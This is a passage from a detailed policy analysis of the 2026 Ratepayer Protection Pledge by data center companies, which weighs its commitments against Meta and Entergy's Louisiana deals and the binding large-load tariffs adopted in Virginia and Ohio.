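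The Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators, expects the companies to have "a difficult time living up to such a guarantee". It sees strong evidence that data centers are already raising household costs in the restructured parts of PJM. In June 2025, the standard price for electricity supply around Chicago rose by 3 cents to about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The increase added $100 to $200 a year to most household bills, and the local utility attributed it mainly to the capacity auction.

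But the group argues that data centers aren't solely to blame. Slow permits and long waits for grid connections had held back new plants for years. PJM had also rushed through changes to its auction rules, which led to lawsuits and delays and made it harder for investors to respond to high prices. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) similarly concludes that investors are wary of building because they don't know how much data centers will grow or how PJM will change its market.

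Others put most of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the reconstructed model.

These explanations don't necessarily contradict Bowring's. In the invented region, the price rose by $200 because the next 5,000 MW of capacity was so expensive. If developers had been able to build more plants beforehand, the same demand might have raised the price by only $20. Removing either the data centers or the obstacles to building would have prevented most of the increase, so both can be causes of the same increase. The technology companies can pay for new plants, but they can't rewrite PJM's rules or approve their own permits.

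### Data centers that were running before the pledge

If the first commitment doesn't cover data centers that were already operating, their effect on prices will continue. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM's market monitor found that requiring new data centers to bring their own generation would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, but "the impact of embedded data center load would remain".

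Suppose the 5,000 MW of data centers in the example opened before the pledge, and the same companies now add another 5,000 MW with matching supply. The pledge prevents a second price increase, but the price stays at $300, so households keep paying for the first.

Older contracts that supply data centers from existing power plants raise a similar problem. Amazon, for example, agreed to put a data center next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which was already supplying the region. If a data center takes 1,000 MW from an existing plant, other customers need 1,000 MW from somewhere else. The pledge should prevent new deals of this kind, but it doesn't undo earlier ones.

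The companies can reasonably reply that they built those data centers under the rules of the time, and that nobody asks the owner of an old factory to pay for its effect on the market. That may be a fair reason to exempt existing data centers, but exempting them doesn't lower household bills.

### Who caused the cost of a shared substation?

A company that wants to pay for every grid upgrade it requires may not be able to tell how much it owes. Suppose a town and a neighboring data center each need a new substation. Separate substations would cost $70 million for the town and $90 million for the data center, but a shared one would cost $120 million.

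The data center could offer $50 million (the amount it adds to the town's cost), $90 million (what it would have spent on its own), or, if it used two-thirds of the capacity, $80 million. By the usual economic test, none of these is a subsidy, because neither side pays more than it would alone. But the town's share ranges from $30 million to $70 million, depending on the offer. If the town's old substation would have lasted another 15 years, the data center caused nearly all of the $120 million cost.

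Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that it is hard to separate the cost of serving data centers from the cost of serving other customers, and noted that utilities in PJM were already investing in the grid before the AI boom. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project, large data centers rarely affect the cost of the local distribution network because they connect to high-voltage transmission lines. The difficulty is mostly in separating the costs of transmission, which serves many customers at once.

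Paying the approved rate doesn't guarantee that a company covers the costs it creates for the grid. American Affairs compares two data centers of 500 MW each, one needing $1 billion of new grid equipment and the other $100 million. Many take-or-pay contracts base the guaranteed payment on the utility's average cost, so both companies would guarantee the same amount. The first could honor its contract in full and still leave other customers to pay part of the $1 billion.

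This matters more now because new equipment costs far more than the equipment already in customers' rates. According to American Affairs, wire and cable prices have risen 152 percent since the start of 2019 and transformer prices 89 percent, compared with 29 percent for consumer prices. Interest rates on utilities' debt have also risen. The essay concludes that nearly every megawatt a utility adds today will cost more than the average. Places with spare grid capacity can be exceptions. North Dakota had the fastest demand growth of any state between 2019 and 2024 and the largest fall in retail prices, partly because earlier oil booms had left some of its grid capacity unused.

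American Affairs suggests that data centers pay the utility's estimate of the added cost before construction. If a line later proved useful to other customers, those customers would gradually repay part of the cost. It also proposes an "open season", which gas pipeline companies already use. The utility would announce how much capacity it could add, and data centers would make binding bids for it. Construction would go ahead only if the bids exceeded the cost, and any surplus would reduce other customers' rates.

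Prepayment protects other customers well if the estimate is accurate. But somebody still has to decide how much of a shared line's cost the data center caused, and many utilities have opposed letting customers prepay.

### Competition for gas and equipment

Even a data center that never uses the grid can raise electricity bills if it runs on natural gas, because its gas comes from the same market that supplies households' power plants. A typical efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to produce a megawatt-hour, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If data centers raised the price of gas by 50 cents per million Btu, a household that bought 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month from such plants would pay an extra $3.50 a month. Households that heat with gas would also pay more for heating.

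State regulation offers little protection here because utilities generally pass fuel costs on to customers. American Affairs gives the example of an Oklahoma utility that bought gas at extreme prices during a 2021 winter storm. Its customers are repaying the cost through a surcharge of roughly $7 a month that will last about two decades.

Technology companies also compete with utilities for turbines and transformers. A company that outbids a utility for the next available turbine still pays the full cost of its own plant, but the utility's customers have to wait longer or pay more for theirs.

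These effects should weaken over time, since gas companies can drill more wells and manufacturers can expand their factories. It would also be unusual to make data centers compensate other buyers for higher fuel prices, since no other industry does so. But the pledge made a general promise to protect consumers from price hikes due to data centers' "energy and infrastructure requirements", and a higher gas price seems to count.

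### Data centers with their own power plants

A data center that generates its own electricity usually still wants a grid connection in case its plant breaks down. Ari Peskoe told Inside Climate News that such facilities therefore generally need a deal with the utility. McDermott notes that the pledge does not make clear how much a company with on-site power would pay toward the grid.

Suppose a utility spends $40 million a year on lines and substations that can carry a data center's full 500 MW, but the data center needs them for only 2 percent of the year. If the utility charges $10 for each megawatt-hour it delivers, it collects less than $900,000, and other customers have to pay the remaining $39 million. The utility can avoid this by charging for the 500 MW it keeps available, regardless of how much the data center uses. This would fit the third commitment if the company and the utility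 agreed to apply that commitment to backup service.

A new data center with no grid connection doesn't shift grid costs onto other customers, because the utility never built anything for it. Those customers only miss the chance to share their existing costs with it. The objection is stronger when a large customer leaves the grid, since the utility must then recover the same fixed costs from fewer sales.

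On-site power can still benefit households overall by holding down wholesale prices, as it did in the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues.

A company could keep every promise about electricity bills and still make the air worse for people living nearby. Residents of South Memphis accuse xAI of running gas turbines without permits and polluting the area, Inside Climate News reported. The backup generators in the fifth commitment are mostly diesel, and running them more often to support the grid could also add to local pollution. Jackson Morris of the Natural Resources Defense Council called bringing your own power "part of the right answer", but said that it does nothing by itself to prevent more air pollution. The pledge doesn't require gas, so companies could choose solar panels and batteries, though a company in a hurry may prefer gas. Air pollution laws apply whatever they build.

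## What do the pledge's defenders say, and have the signatories acted on it?

The best case for the pledge holds even if no one can enforce it. Its defenders argue that the largest new buyers of power publicly accepted a standard long before a law could have passed, and that regulators and politicians can now hold them to it.

### The case for a voluntary promise

The pledge came together faster than legislation. Seven companies signed it eight days after Trump announced it, while the House bill on the same subject didn't get through committee until July. In California, a 2025 bill to give data centers their own electricity rate ended up as an order for a study, according to CalMatters (2025). But a promise is easier to agree on quickly when it leaves out the price, the length of the contract and the penalty, the terms that legislators and commissions spend most of their time arguing about.

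The pledge also committed companies that had recently resisted special terms for data centers. Lapowsky (2026) recalls in *Big Tech's Affordability Fight is Finally Here* that in the summer of 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, were fighting a plan to make data centers in Ohio pay their own way. When the state's commission went ahead with the plan, the coalition objected that regulators shouldn't single out one industry for "disparate rate treatment". Less than a year later, the three companies promised to negotiate "separate rate structures" wherever they build. Consumer advocates in other states can now quote that promise back to them.

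The industry had begun to change its position before the pledge. On 13 January, Microsoft promised in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) that its data centers wouldn't raise local electricity prices. It would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover its data centers' electricity costs, according to E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said it was "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to bear the added cost, Latitude Media reported. OpenAI and Anthropic soon made their own promises.

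Trump can claim some credit for Microsoft's January announcement. Hours before it, he wrote online that technology companies must "pay their own way" and that Microsoft would go first. But his influence then came from political pressure, and the pledge that companies signed in March added little for those that had already made the same promise. In Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge*, Rich Powell, who heads the Clean Energy Buyers Association, praises the pledge but describes it as formalizing a commitment that was already well underway.

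The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes much government regulation, makes the fullest argument against turning the pledge into law. Its *TPA Welcomes Trump’s Tech Energy Pledge, Warns Against Mandates and Unequal Treatment* (2026) quotes its chief regulatory analyst, Juan Londoño, who says the best way to serve a data center may be a dedicated power plant in one region and a stronger transmission network in another. He argues that a badly designed mandate would force companies into the wrong choice and could harm consumers. He also thinks factories and other large customers should face the same rules as data centers, because they place comparable demands on the grid.

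Londoño has a point about equal treatment, since a 300-megawatt factory and a 300-megawatt data center need similar substations. His case for flexibility is weaker. He describes the pledge as letting companies decide whether to add generation, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates, but the text commits them to all three. A state mandate could also allow flexibility by requiring data centers to cover the full cost of serving them while letting each company choose between a gas plant, batteries and a new line.

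The association of state commissions welcomed the pledge because it leaves rates to the states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026) supports the principle that operators "should pay their own way" and says that costs should be allocated "fairly and transparently". The call for transparency goes further than the pledge, which doesn't require the companies to publish anything.

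Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their word. NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, tells local officials in *Tech Signs the White House’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge* that the pledge makes the decision to welcome data centers "straightforward". Most Americans oppose having a data center nearby, so a company that visibly raised one town's bills could struggle to get permission in the next. But this incentive only works if people can tell which company raised their bills, and usually they can't. NetChoice also writes that residents' concerns about energy "have been answered", though the companies had only promised the day before to address them.

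### Who joined in July 2026?

On 23 July, Trump gathered utility executives, data center developers and governors at the Environmental Protection Agency's headquarters to announce a much larger list of signatories. The White House said that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had joined, including 55 utilities and 27 developers (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). The utilities included NextEra, Duke, Southern and Pacific Gas & Electric, and the developers included Equinix and Digital Realty. MeriTalk instead reports more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers, probably because it counts electric cooperatives as sellers.

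All 23 governors who signed were Republicans. Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them. Three Republicans also did not sign: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). Not signing doesn't necessarily mean weaker protection. DeSantis had signed a law in May that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses.

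The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* now counts more than 300 organizations. It says together they cover about 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses and protect 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby".

The total of 300 overstates how many separate decision-makers have signed, because the list includes both American Electric Power and seven utilities it owns, as well as several trade associations and some of their own members. The 80 percent figure measures the size of the utilities that signed, not the share of data centers covered or the share of households with a tariff that protects them.

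### Does a utility's signature add any duty?

The White House presents the new signatures as its answer to doubts about enforcement. The EPA says the pledge "extends those obligations" to utilities, developers and states.

But the five commitments were written for companies that run data centers, and the White House lists no others for utilities or governors. The commitments make little sense for a utility, because a utility that promised to pay the full cost of a new power plant would still have to collect the money from its customers. The pledge doesn't specify which customers would pay.

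Many utilities said that signing changed nothing. In the White House's collection of supportive statements, *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers*, Indiana Michigan Power says it is "reaffirming the approach it is already taking". Oklahoma Gas & Electric refers to a large-load tariff it had already proposed. The chief executive of PPL, which owns utilities in several states, says the pledge is consistent with his company's approach and points to the company's "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs". Those tariffs would bind PPL and its customers even if PPL had never signed the pledge.

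A signature could matter more from a utility that sets its own rates. The Omaha Public Power District, Arizona's Salt River Project and the Tennessee Valley Authority all signed, as did well over a hundred cooperatives and their associations. Many of their boards could adopt a data center rate that matches the pledge without asking a state commission. But they would still have to vote for it, and the pledge sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the rate should include.

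The developers' signatures probably add the most, because developers own data centers and the commitments apply to them as written. Equinix and Digital Realty run colocation data centers, which Rana, Kaps and Netessine linked to higher electricity prices. If that finding is right, the March pledge left out the part of the industry with the clearest effect on prices, and the July expansion added some of it.

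Governors can act on their signatures by using powers they already have. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, ordered officials on 25 June to develop protections for ratepayers, four weeks before he signed the pledge. Under the resulting framework, released on 29 October, a company that wants the state's sales tax exemption for data centers must submit a written statement of its commitments in eight areas, including protecting existing customers from additional costs. This gives the state a tax exemption to withhold, which the pledge does not. But Logan Atkinson Burke, who directs the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, sees no clear legal way for the state's development agency to force a company to comply, according to Mckendry (2026), in *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*.

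### What have the signatories done since March?

The White House says the pledge is "already delivering real relief". Its July announcement, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), gives seven examples:

- **Michigan:** DTE Energy's agreements with Google and Oracle should save customers billions of dollars.
- **Indiana:** NiSource's arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent company should return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years.
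- **Georgia:** Southern Company is freezing base rates through 2029, saving a typical household more than $100 a year.
- **Mississippi:** Entergy's agreement with Amazon is worth about $2 billion to customers.
- **Wisconsin:** Data center developers will cover all the energy and infrastructure costs of their sites, supporting a five-year rate freeze by Alliant Energy.
- **Louisiana:** Meta is paying the full cost of connecting its data center in Richland Parish.
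- **Texas:** Crusoe is powering a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene with its own gas generation and batteries.

These may all be good deals for customers, but the announcement doesn't date the agreements or explain how the savings were calculated, so it can't show that the pledge caused them. In February, before the companies signed the pledge, Entergy was already forecasting about $5 billion in savings from its data center agreements. A rate freeze is also weak evidence that data centers are covering their costs, because base rates generally exclude fuel, and a utility can postpone other costs until the freeze ends.

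The claim about Louisiana covers only the cost of connecting a data center, which is part of the "full cost" of energy and infrastructure that Meta promised to pay. Most of the dispute there concerns the other costs.

Microsoft's January promise should be easier to check than most, because a request for higher rates would normally leave a record at a state commission. In May, the company repeated the promise in a leaflet for communities, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026). In it, Microsoft says it will pay rates "high enough to cover our electricity costs" and work with utilities to add supply, but it names no utility or rate. The best evidence of a change in behavior would be a rate case in which Microsoft asked to pay more than the utility had proposed.

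### Meta in Louisiana

Meta's data center in Richland Parish is much better documented, because Entergy needs the state commission's approval to build the power plants for it. The commission approved the first three gas plants in August 2025, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), so the 2026 pledge had nothing to do with those.

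On 27 March 2026, 23 days after Meta signed the pledge, Entergy announced a second agreement with Meta, under which it would build seven more gas plants totalling more than 5,200 megawatts, batteries and about 240 miles of transmission lines, all "paid for by Meta". Both companies said the agreement fitted the pledge. They had almost certainly been negotiating for longer than three weeks, so the pledge is unlikely to have led to the deal, though it could have affected the final terms.

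Two very different groups have compared the agreement with what Meta promised. Paul Arbaje of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is challenging the seven plants before the commission, wrote *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (2026). *Entergy’s New Mega-Deal* is from the Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana that welcomes the investment. It turns the pledge's five commitments into a checklist for judging the deal, the kind of use the pledge's defenders hoped for.

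| Commitment | What Meta and Entergy have proposed | What remains unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for new power | For 20 years, Meta's minimum charges would cover the plants' yearly capital and fixed operating costs | Who pays for three of the plants after that, and whether Meta needs all seven |
| Pay for grid upgrades | Entergy says Meta will pay for the new lines | The Pelican Institute describes Meta as funding "most" of the added costs |
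| Pay whether or not it uses the power | The minimum charges are due regardless of use | They exclude fuel and major maintenance, and other customers may have to pay if Meta leaves early |

Entergy estimates that its two agreements with Meta will benefit other customers by $2.65 billion. That would be about $10 a month per customer if spread evenly over 20 years and 1.1 million customers, though large industrial customers would probably receive more and households less.

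Arbaje argues that the benefit could easily disappear. Entergy expects the seven new plants and their equipment to cost $28.5 billion and bring in $30.4 billion in revenue over 20 years, a difference of $1.9 billion. If Meta doesn't renew its contract, the benefit falls to $991 million, and a 3.5 percent increase in costs would then eliminate it. Arbaje points out that the estimated capital cost of the first phase rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May.

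That comparison is a little unfair, because Meta's minimum charges include capital costs. If its payments rose with construction costs, an overrun wouldn't reduce the benefit to other customers. The concern about fuel and maintenance is more convincing. Entergy would recover these costs through a charge that all customers pay according to their use. Some of the costs are fixed, such as reserving space on a gas pipeline, so if Meta used less electricity than expected, everyone else would pay a larger share.

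The other weakness is the length of the contract. Three of the seven plants would take 32 years to pay off. Arbaje estimates that about $3.4 billion of the cost of the plants and batteries could remain unpaid when Meta's contract ends, and the Pelican Institute also asks who would pay for the final decade. Customers would get something for the money, since the plants could keep running, but they would be paying for plants that Entergy built for someone else, whether or not they needed them. Meta could leave at the end of its contract without breaking the pledge, which sets no contract length.

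Meta's financing adds to the concern about an early exit. Meta sold 80 percent of the data center to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and leased it back for four years, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. The commission declined to investigate. The sale came before the pledge, and ending the lease wouldn't by itself end Meta's electricity contract. But it would make leaving easier, and if Meta left, the proposed agreement would let Entergy ask to keep the plants and charge its remaining customers for them.

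Nobody outside the companies can check how much power the data center will need. In July, a judge at the commission ordered Meta to produce documents about its electricity demand and the jobs it would create. Meta called the subpoena "unreasonable, oppressive", according to Straight Arrow News' *Meta fights order to disclose job, power figures*. Meta's president joined Trump at the July event while the company was fighting the order, Earthjustice noted. On 12 August, the commissioners voted three to one in Meta's favor, as McEwen (2026) reported in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*. Meta may have had legitimate commercial reasons for secrecy, but without its demand figures, opponents can't properly test Entergy's claim that Meta will cover its costs.

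The case also shows why signatures from utilities may not reassure critics. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that an Entergy vice president twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions supporting projects by Meta and Hyundai. The White House counts Entergy's support as part of the answer to doubts about enforcement, but Entergy earns a return on what it builds for Meta and was helping to draft its regulators' decisions.

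Meta has since agreed to pay more in a related case, over Entergy's plan to buy Cottonwood, a 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas, originally for about $1.8 billion. Entergy's Louisiana president said no single customer was driving the purchase. But R. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, testified that the size and timing of Meta's demand were "the principal drivers of the near-term shortfall" that Entergy gave as its reason for buying the plant. By late July, one analyst thought the purchase was "increasingly in doubt", according to Walton's (2026) *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*.

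Under a proposed settlement filed on 4 December, Meta would contribute $331 million. One subsidiary would pay $238 million toward another Entergy plant, reducing what other customers pay for it. The seller would also cut Cottonwood's price by $100 million, but would recover $93 million of that by charging more for equipment for Meta's second data center. Another Meta subsidiary would pay for that equipment through its electric bills.

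Entergy estimates that Cottonwood would add $3.60 to a typical household's monthly bill in the first year, down from $7.27 under the original plan. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours once the other plant opens, which Entergy projects for October 2030.

This is the clearest example of a signatory agreeing to pay more after March, and the pledge may have made it awkward for Meta to refuse. But the settlement followed months of controversy, and Entergy needed the commission's approval for the purchase. Those pressures would have existed without the pledge. Other customers would still pay part of the cost of a shortage that Sisung attributes mainly to Meta.

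None of this was final in early December. The commission was due to vote on Cottonwood and the seven new plants on 16 December, and opponents had asked a court to stop the vote on the new plants (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

### Lobbying after the signing

In California, industry groups opposed SB 886, a bill that would have made one of the pledge's promises enforceable. It required the state's utility commission to set a tariff covering data centers' transmission, distribution and generation costs, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 886* (2026). In March, the month of the signing, the groups wrote that lawmakers shouldn't single out data centers. They also feared that another part of the bill could force data centers to cut computing that hospitals and governments rely on, Canary Media's *Major data center bills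 advance in California despite industry pushback* reports.

Matthew Freedman, an attorney at the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told the Associated Press that "the same tech companies" that signed the pledge were opposing state efforts to make them keep it. He was more precise in the Comstock's article *Polls show voters are turning sharply against data centers*, naming the Data Center Coalition, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Chamber of Commerce as "proxies" for the industry. A trade group's position doesn't prove what each member wants, but Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Data Center Coalition, and any of them could have publicly supported the tariff.

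The coalition has at least been consistent. It objected to special treatment in Ohio in 2025 and in California in 2026, and it supported the U.S. House bill until a committee narrowed it to data centers. A company could accept this position and still keep the pledge by paying a separate rate that applied to all very large customers, which would also satisfy Londoño. But the position wouldn't justify opposing a data center tariff in a state without a broader one.

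Despite the opposition, California lawmakers announced a compromise on the bill on 28 August, with Governor Gavin Newsom's participation, and both houses passed it three days later, according to Pillsbury (2026).

Ben Green sees a wider contradiction, saying in August that companies claim they want to be good neighbors while "fighting back against moratorium bills and other regulations" (Hindi, 2026, *Can tech companies win over communities skeptical of AI data centers?*). Opposing a moratorium doesn't conflict with the pledge, which assumes that companies will keep building and asks them to pay for the power. Opposing a tariff that would make them pay is harder to reconcile with the pledge.

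## What binding rules have states adopted?

The main binding alternative to the pledge is the large-load tariff, which sets prices and terms for very large customers. Once a state commission approves one, the utility must apply it to every customer it covers, including companies that never signed the pledge. If a customer doesn't pay, the utility can keep the customer's collateral, cut off its power or sue. If the utility doesn't apply the tariff, the commission can order it to, and a consumer advocate can file a complaint.

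Most of these tariffs combine the same few terms, and each term makes part of the pledge enforceable.

| Term | What the customer must do | Commitment it makes enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rate class | Pay rates set for large loads as a group | Third: "separate rate structures" |
| Minimum payment | Pay for a set share of the capacity it reserved | Third: pay "whether they use the electricity or not" |
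| Contract length | Keep paying for a fixed number of years | Third: supplies the length that the pledge leaves out |
| Exit fee | Pay some or all of the remaining minimums if it leaves early | Third: the duty to pay survives a closure |
| Collateral | Provide cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee | Third: the utility can collect if the company fails |
| Upfront connection costs | Pay for lines and substations before they go into service | Second: pay for delivery upgrades |

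None of these terms enforces the pledge's first commitment, to supply new power. A minimum charge for generation makes a data center help pay for power plants, but it doesn't ensure that anyone builds a new one in time.

### Virginia's rule

Virginia adopted its rule on 25 November 2025, three months before Trump announced the pledge. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) creates a new rate class, GS-5, for Dominion Energy's largest customers. The class covers customers that demand at least 25 megawatts at one site and have a load factor (average use divided by maximum use) of at least 75 percent. Data centers run around the clock, so most large ones should qualify, while a factory that closes at night may not.

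A new customer in the class must sign a 14-year contract. Each month, it pays for at least 85 percent of the distribution and transmission capacity it contracted for and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity, even if it uses less. If it closes or defaults, it owes an exit fee equal to the minimum payments left on the contract. It must also post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, which good credit can reduce by up to 70 percent. A 500-megawatt data center would post between $225 million and $750 million. Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year.

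The order lets customers take up to four of the 14 years to build up to their full demand. With three years' notice, they can also give up 20 percent of their capacity at no cost, and another 30 percent if someone else agrees to take it.

The class takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it hasn't yet protected anyone. The contract and collateral terms apply only to customers that sign up and start service on or after that date. The minimum payments also apply to existing customers, except those that Dominion was already serving before 2016. The commission also exempted some customers that buy from competing suppliers, but only from the generation minimum. Unlike the pledge, the rule clearly covers some data centers that were already running.

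The order contains unusually direct evidence on whether those data centers had been paying their share. Dominion's cost study compared the returns it earned from each class of customers in 2024. A class's return is what was left of its payments after expenses, as a percentage of the investment that serves it. The customers that will make up GS-5 produced a return of 6.28 percent overall, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, and 3.01 percent on transmission. The large customers left in the old class produced 20.75 percent overall and 22.41 percent on transmission.

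A positive return means that the data centers covered their running costs and contributed something to Dominion's profit, which is consistent with the earlier finding that data centers in Virginia had covered their costs. But other customer classes contributed far more per dollar of investment. The result also depends on how the study divides shared costs, and the commission thought that the method needed to change. It ordered Dominion to propose three alternative ways of dividing power plant costs in its next rate review, in 2027, and new ways of dividing transmission costs in a separate case.

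Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the delay on power plants. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) is more favorable, and says the new class has "much stronger financial requirements". Both have a point, because the commission settled how much of its bill a data center must guarantee but postponed deciding how large the bill should be. The same order raised a typical household's bill by $11.24 a month in 2026 and will add $2.36 in 2027.

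The commission did protect customers from some speculative spending. Dominion wanted its new rates to include all the spending it forecast for data centers. The commission allowed only the amount supported by signed service agreements and signed or pending construction authorizations. Dominion can ask for more later if the other projects go ahead.

### What do the minimum payments cover?

Suppose a data center contracts for 500 megawatts, at hypothetical prices of $10 a month per kilowatt for wires and $15 for generation, but uses only 200 megawatts.

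| What the data center pays for | Wires | Generation | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 200 MW it uses | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Virginia's minimums (425 MW of wires, 300 MW of generation) | $4.25 million | $4.5 million | $8.75 million |
| All 500 MW | $5.0 million | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |

The minimums bring in $3.75 million a month more than charging for use alone, but they still leave $3.75 million of the full cost uncovered. Most of that gap, $3 million, is for generation. Other customers may not have to pay that part, because Dominion can sell the spare power plants' output in PJM's market or, if demand is growing elsewhere, use the plants to serve it. A substation beside a half-empty data center would be much harder to reuse, which is a good reason to set a higher minimum for wires.

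The gap could widen during the contract. If the data center gave up 20 percent of its capacity, as the contract allows, its contracted capacity would fall to 400 megawatts and its minimum bill to $7 million. The generation minimum also excludes what Dominion spends on capacity in PJM, so nothing guarantees that the data center will pay that part of the cost.

If the data center closed after six years at its original size, the exit fee would be eight years of minimum payments, or $840 million. By then, Dominion would hold at most $429 million in collateral, or $129 million if the company had qualified for the full credit discount. It would have to collect the rest from the company or its guarantor. By granting the discount, Dominion relies on a company with good credit today still being able to pay years later.

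### Ohio's tariff

Ohio acted earlier because its largest utility, AEP Ohio, had stopped accepting new data centers around Columbus. The utility imposed this moratorium in March 2023 while it studied how much demand the grid could take. More than 50 customers were asking for over 30,000 megawatts in an area whose peak demand was about 4,000 megawatts. On 9 July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the utility to lift the moratorium and adopt a data center tariff (PUCO, 2025).

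The commission chose between two rival settlements. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported one, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and several business groups supported the other. The commission adopted AEP Ohio's version, with what the law firm Vorys calls a minor change to the collateral terms.

Walmart (2025) later filed the full order as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. The tariff covers new data centers and expansions above 25 megawatts. A customer has up to four years to reach its full demand, followed by eight years at that level. It can leave after five of those eight years by paying a fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Companies with weaker credit ratings must provide a guarantee or collateral.

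The minimum payment rises with a data center's size, from 72.5 percent of contracted capacity at 50 megawatts to 85 percent above about 117 megawatts. Under the old tariff, the minimum was 65 percent, according to Vorys. The charge covers only delivery, although Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff* describes the new minimum as 85 percent of a customer's subscribed electricity use. AEP Ohio's customers buy their power from competing suppliers or through an auction. In the invented example, Ohio's tariff would guarantee $4.25 million of the $5 million for wires and none of the $7.5 million for generation.

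Under Ohio's settlement, large customers must reimburse the utility for construction costs only if they cancel the project or delay it by more than 12 months. Once the utility finishes the work, that obligation ends, and the customer pays for the equipment through its ordinary rates and minimum charges. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) describe the rule more broadly in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a Brookings Institution commentary, writing that large customers must reimburse the utility for 100 percent of "build-out" costs.

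The losing settlement shows that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had accepted the principle of paying for unused capacity by October 2024, 17 months before they promised it at the White House. Like the winning settlement, it had long contracts and minimum charges, which reached 75 to 85 percent depending on the contract. But it started at 50 megawatts, covered every industry, and applied only where AEP Ohio could prove a shortage of transmission capacity. Customers could leave after five years for a one-year fee, or after seven or nine years without a fee. In Ohio, the companies resisted a contract that was hard to leave and applied only to data centers.

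The tariff exempts data centers that had already signed contracts, unless they expand. This exception is large because data centers accounted for about 4,000 of the 4,400 megawatts of new demand that AEP Ohio had agreed to serve in central Ohio by 2030. AEP Ohio has told customers that the exemption could change in a pending rate case. In August 2026, the commission also ordered data centers to notify the utility before they increase their electricity use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

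### Did Ohio's tariff remove speculative projects?

The clearest early result is that most of the proposed demand in Ohio disappeared once developers had to commit money. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* reports the figures that the utility gave regulators in February 2026:

| Stage | Data center demand |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW |
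| Developers asked for a formal study, for a fee | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
| Developers signed contracts | 5,642 MW |

In E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, an AEP Ohio director said the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers". Study fees were $10,000 to $100,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a data center. Even so, more than half of the proposed demand disappeared before anyone had to sign a long-term contract.

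A more realistic demand forecast helps households even before a data center opens. AEP sends its forecasts to PJM, which buys capacity to meet expected demand. In September 2025, AEP (2025) told PJM that its Ohio queue had reached 38 gigawatts, but its forecast included only the 13 gigawatts whose developers had paid for studies. AEP then reduced that figure to 85 percent, to match the tariff's minimum, which left 11.1 gigawatts, less than a third of the queue.

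Critics argue instead that the fall occurred because AEP Ohio's original projections were too high, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. Before the tariff existed, Sidecat, one of the data center companies in the case, had similarly objected that the utility had no evidence that 30,000 megawatts of demand would soon arrive. If Sidecat was right, much of the 24,000 megawatts that disappeared was never coming. The tariff would still have served its purpose, since the utility might otherwise have built for some of that demand.

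The figures don't show whether the tariff also drove away serious projects. AEP Ohio's count doesn't distinguish a developer that found the terms too expensive and built in another state from one that never had any money. The figures also don't show that anyone's bill is lower. The remaining 5,642 megawatts are more than half of the utility's recent peak demand, and the minimum payments won't really be tested until one of those data centers uses far less power than it reserved.

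### How many states have rules?

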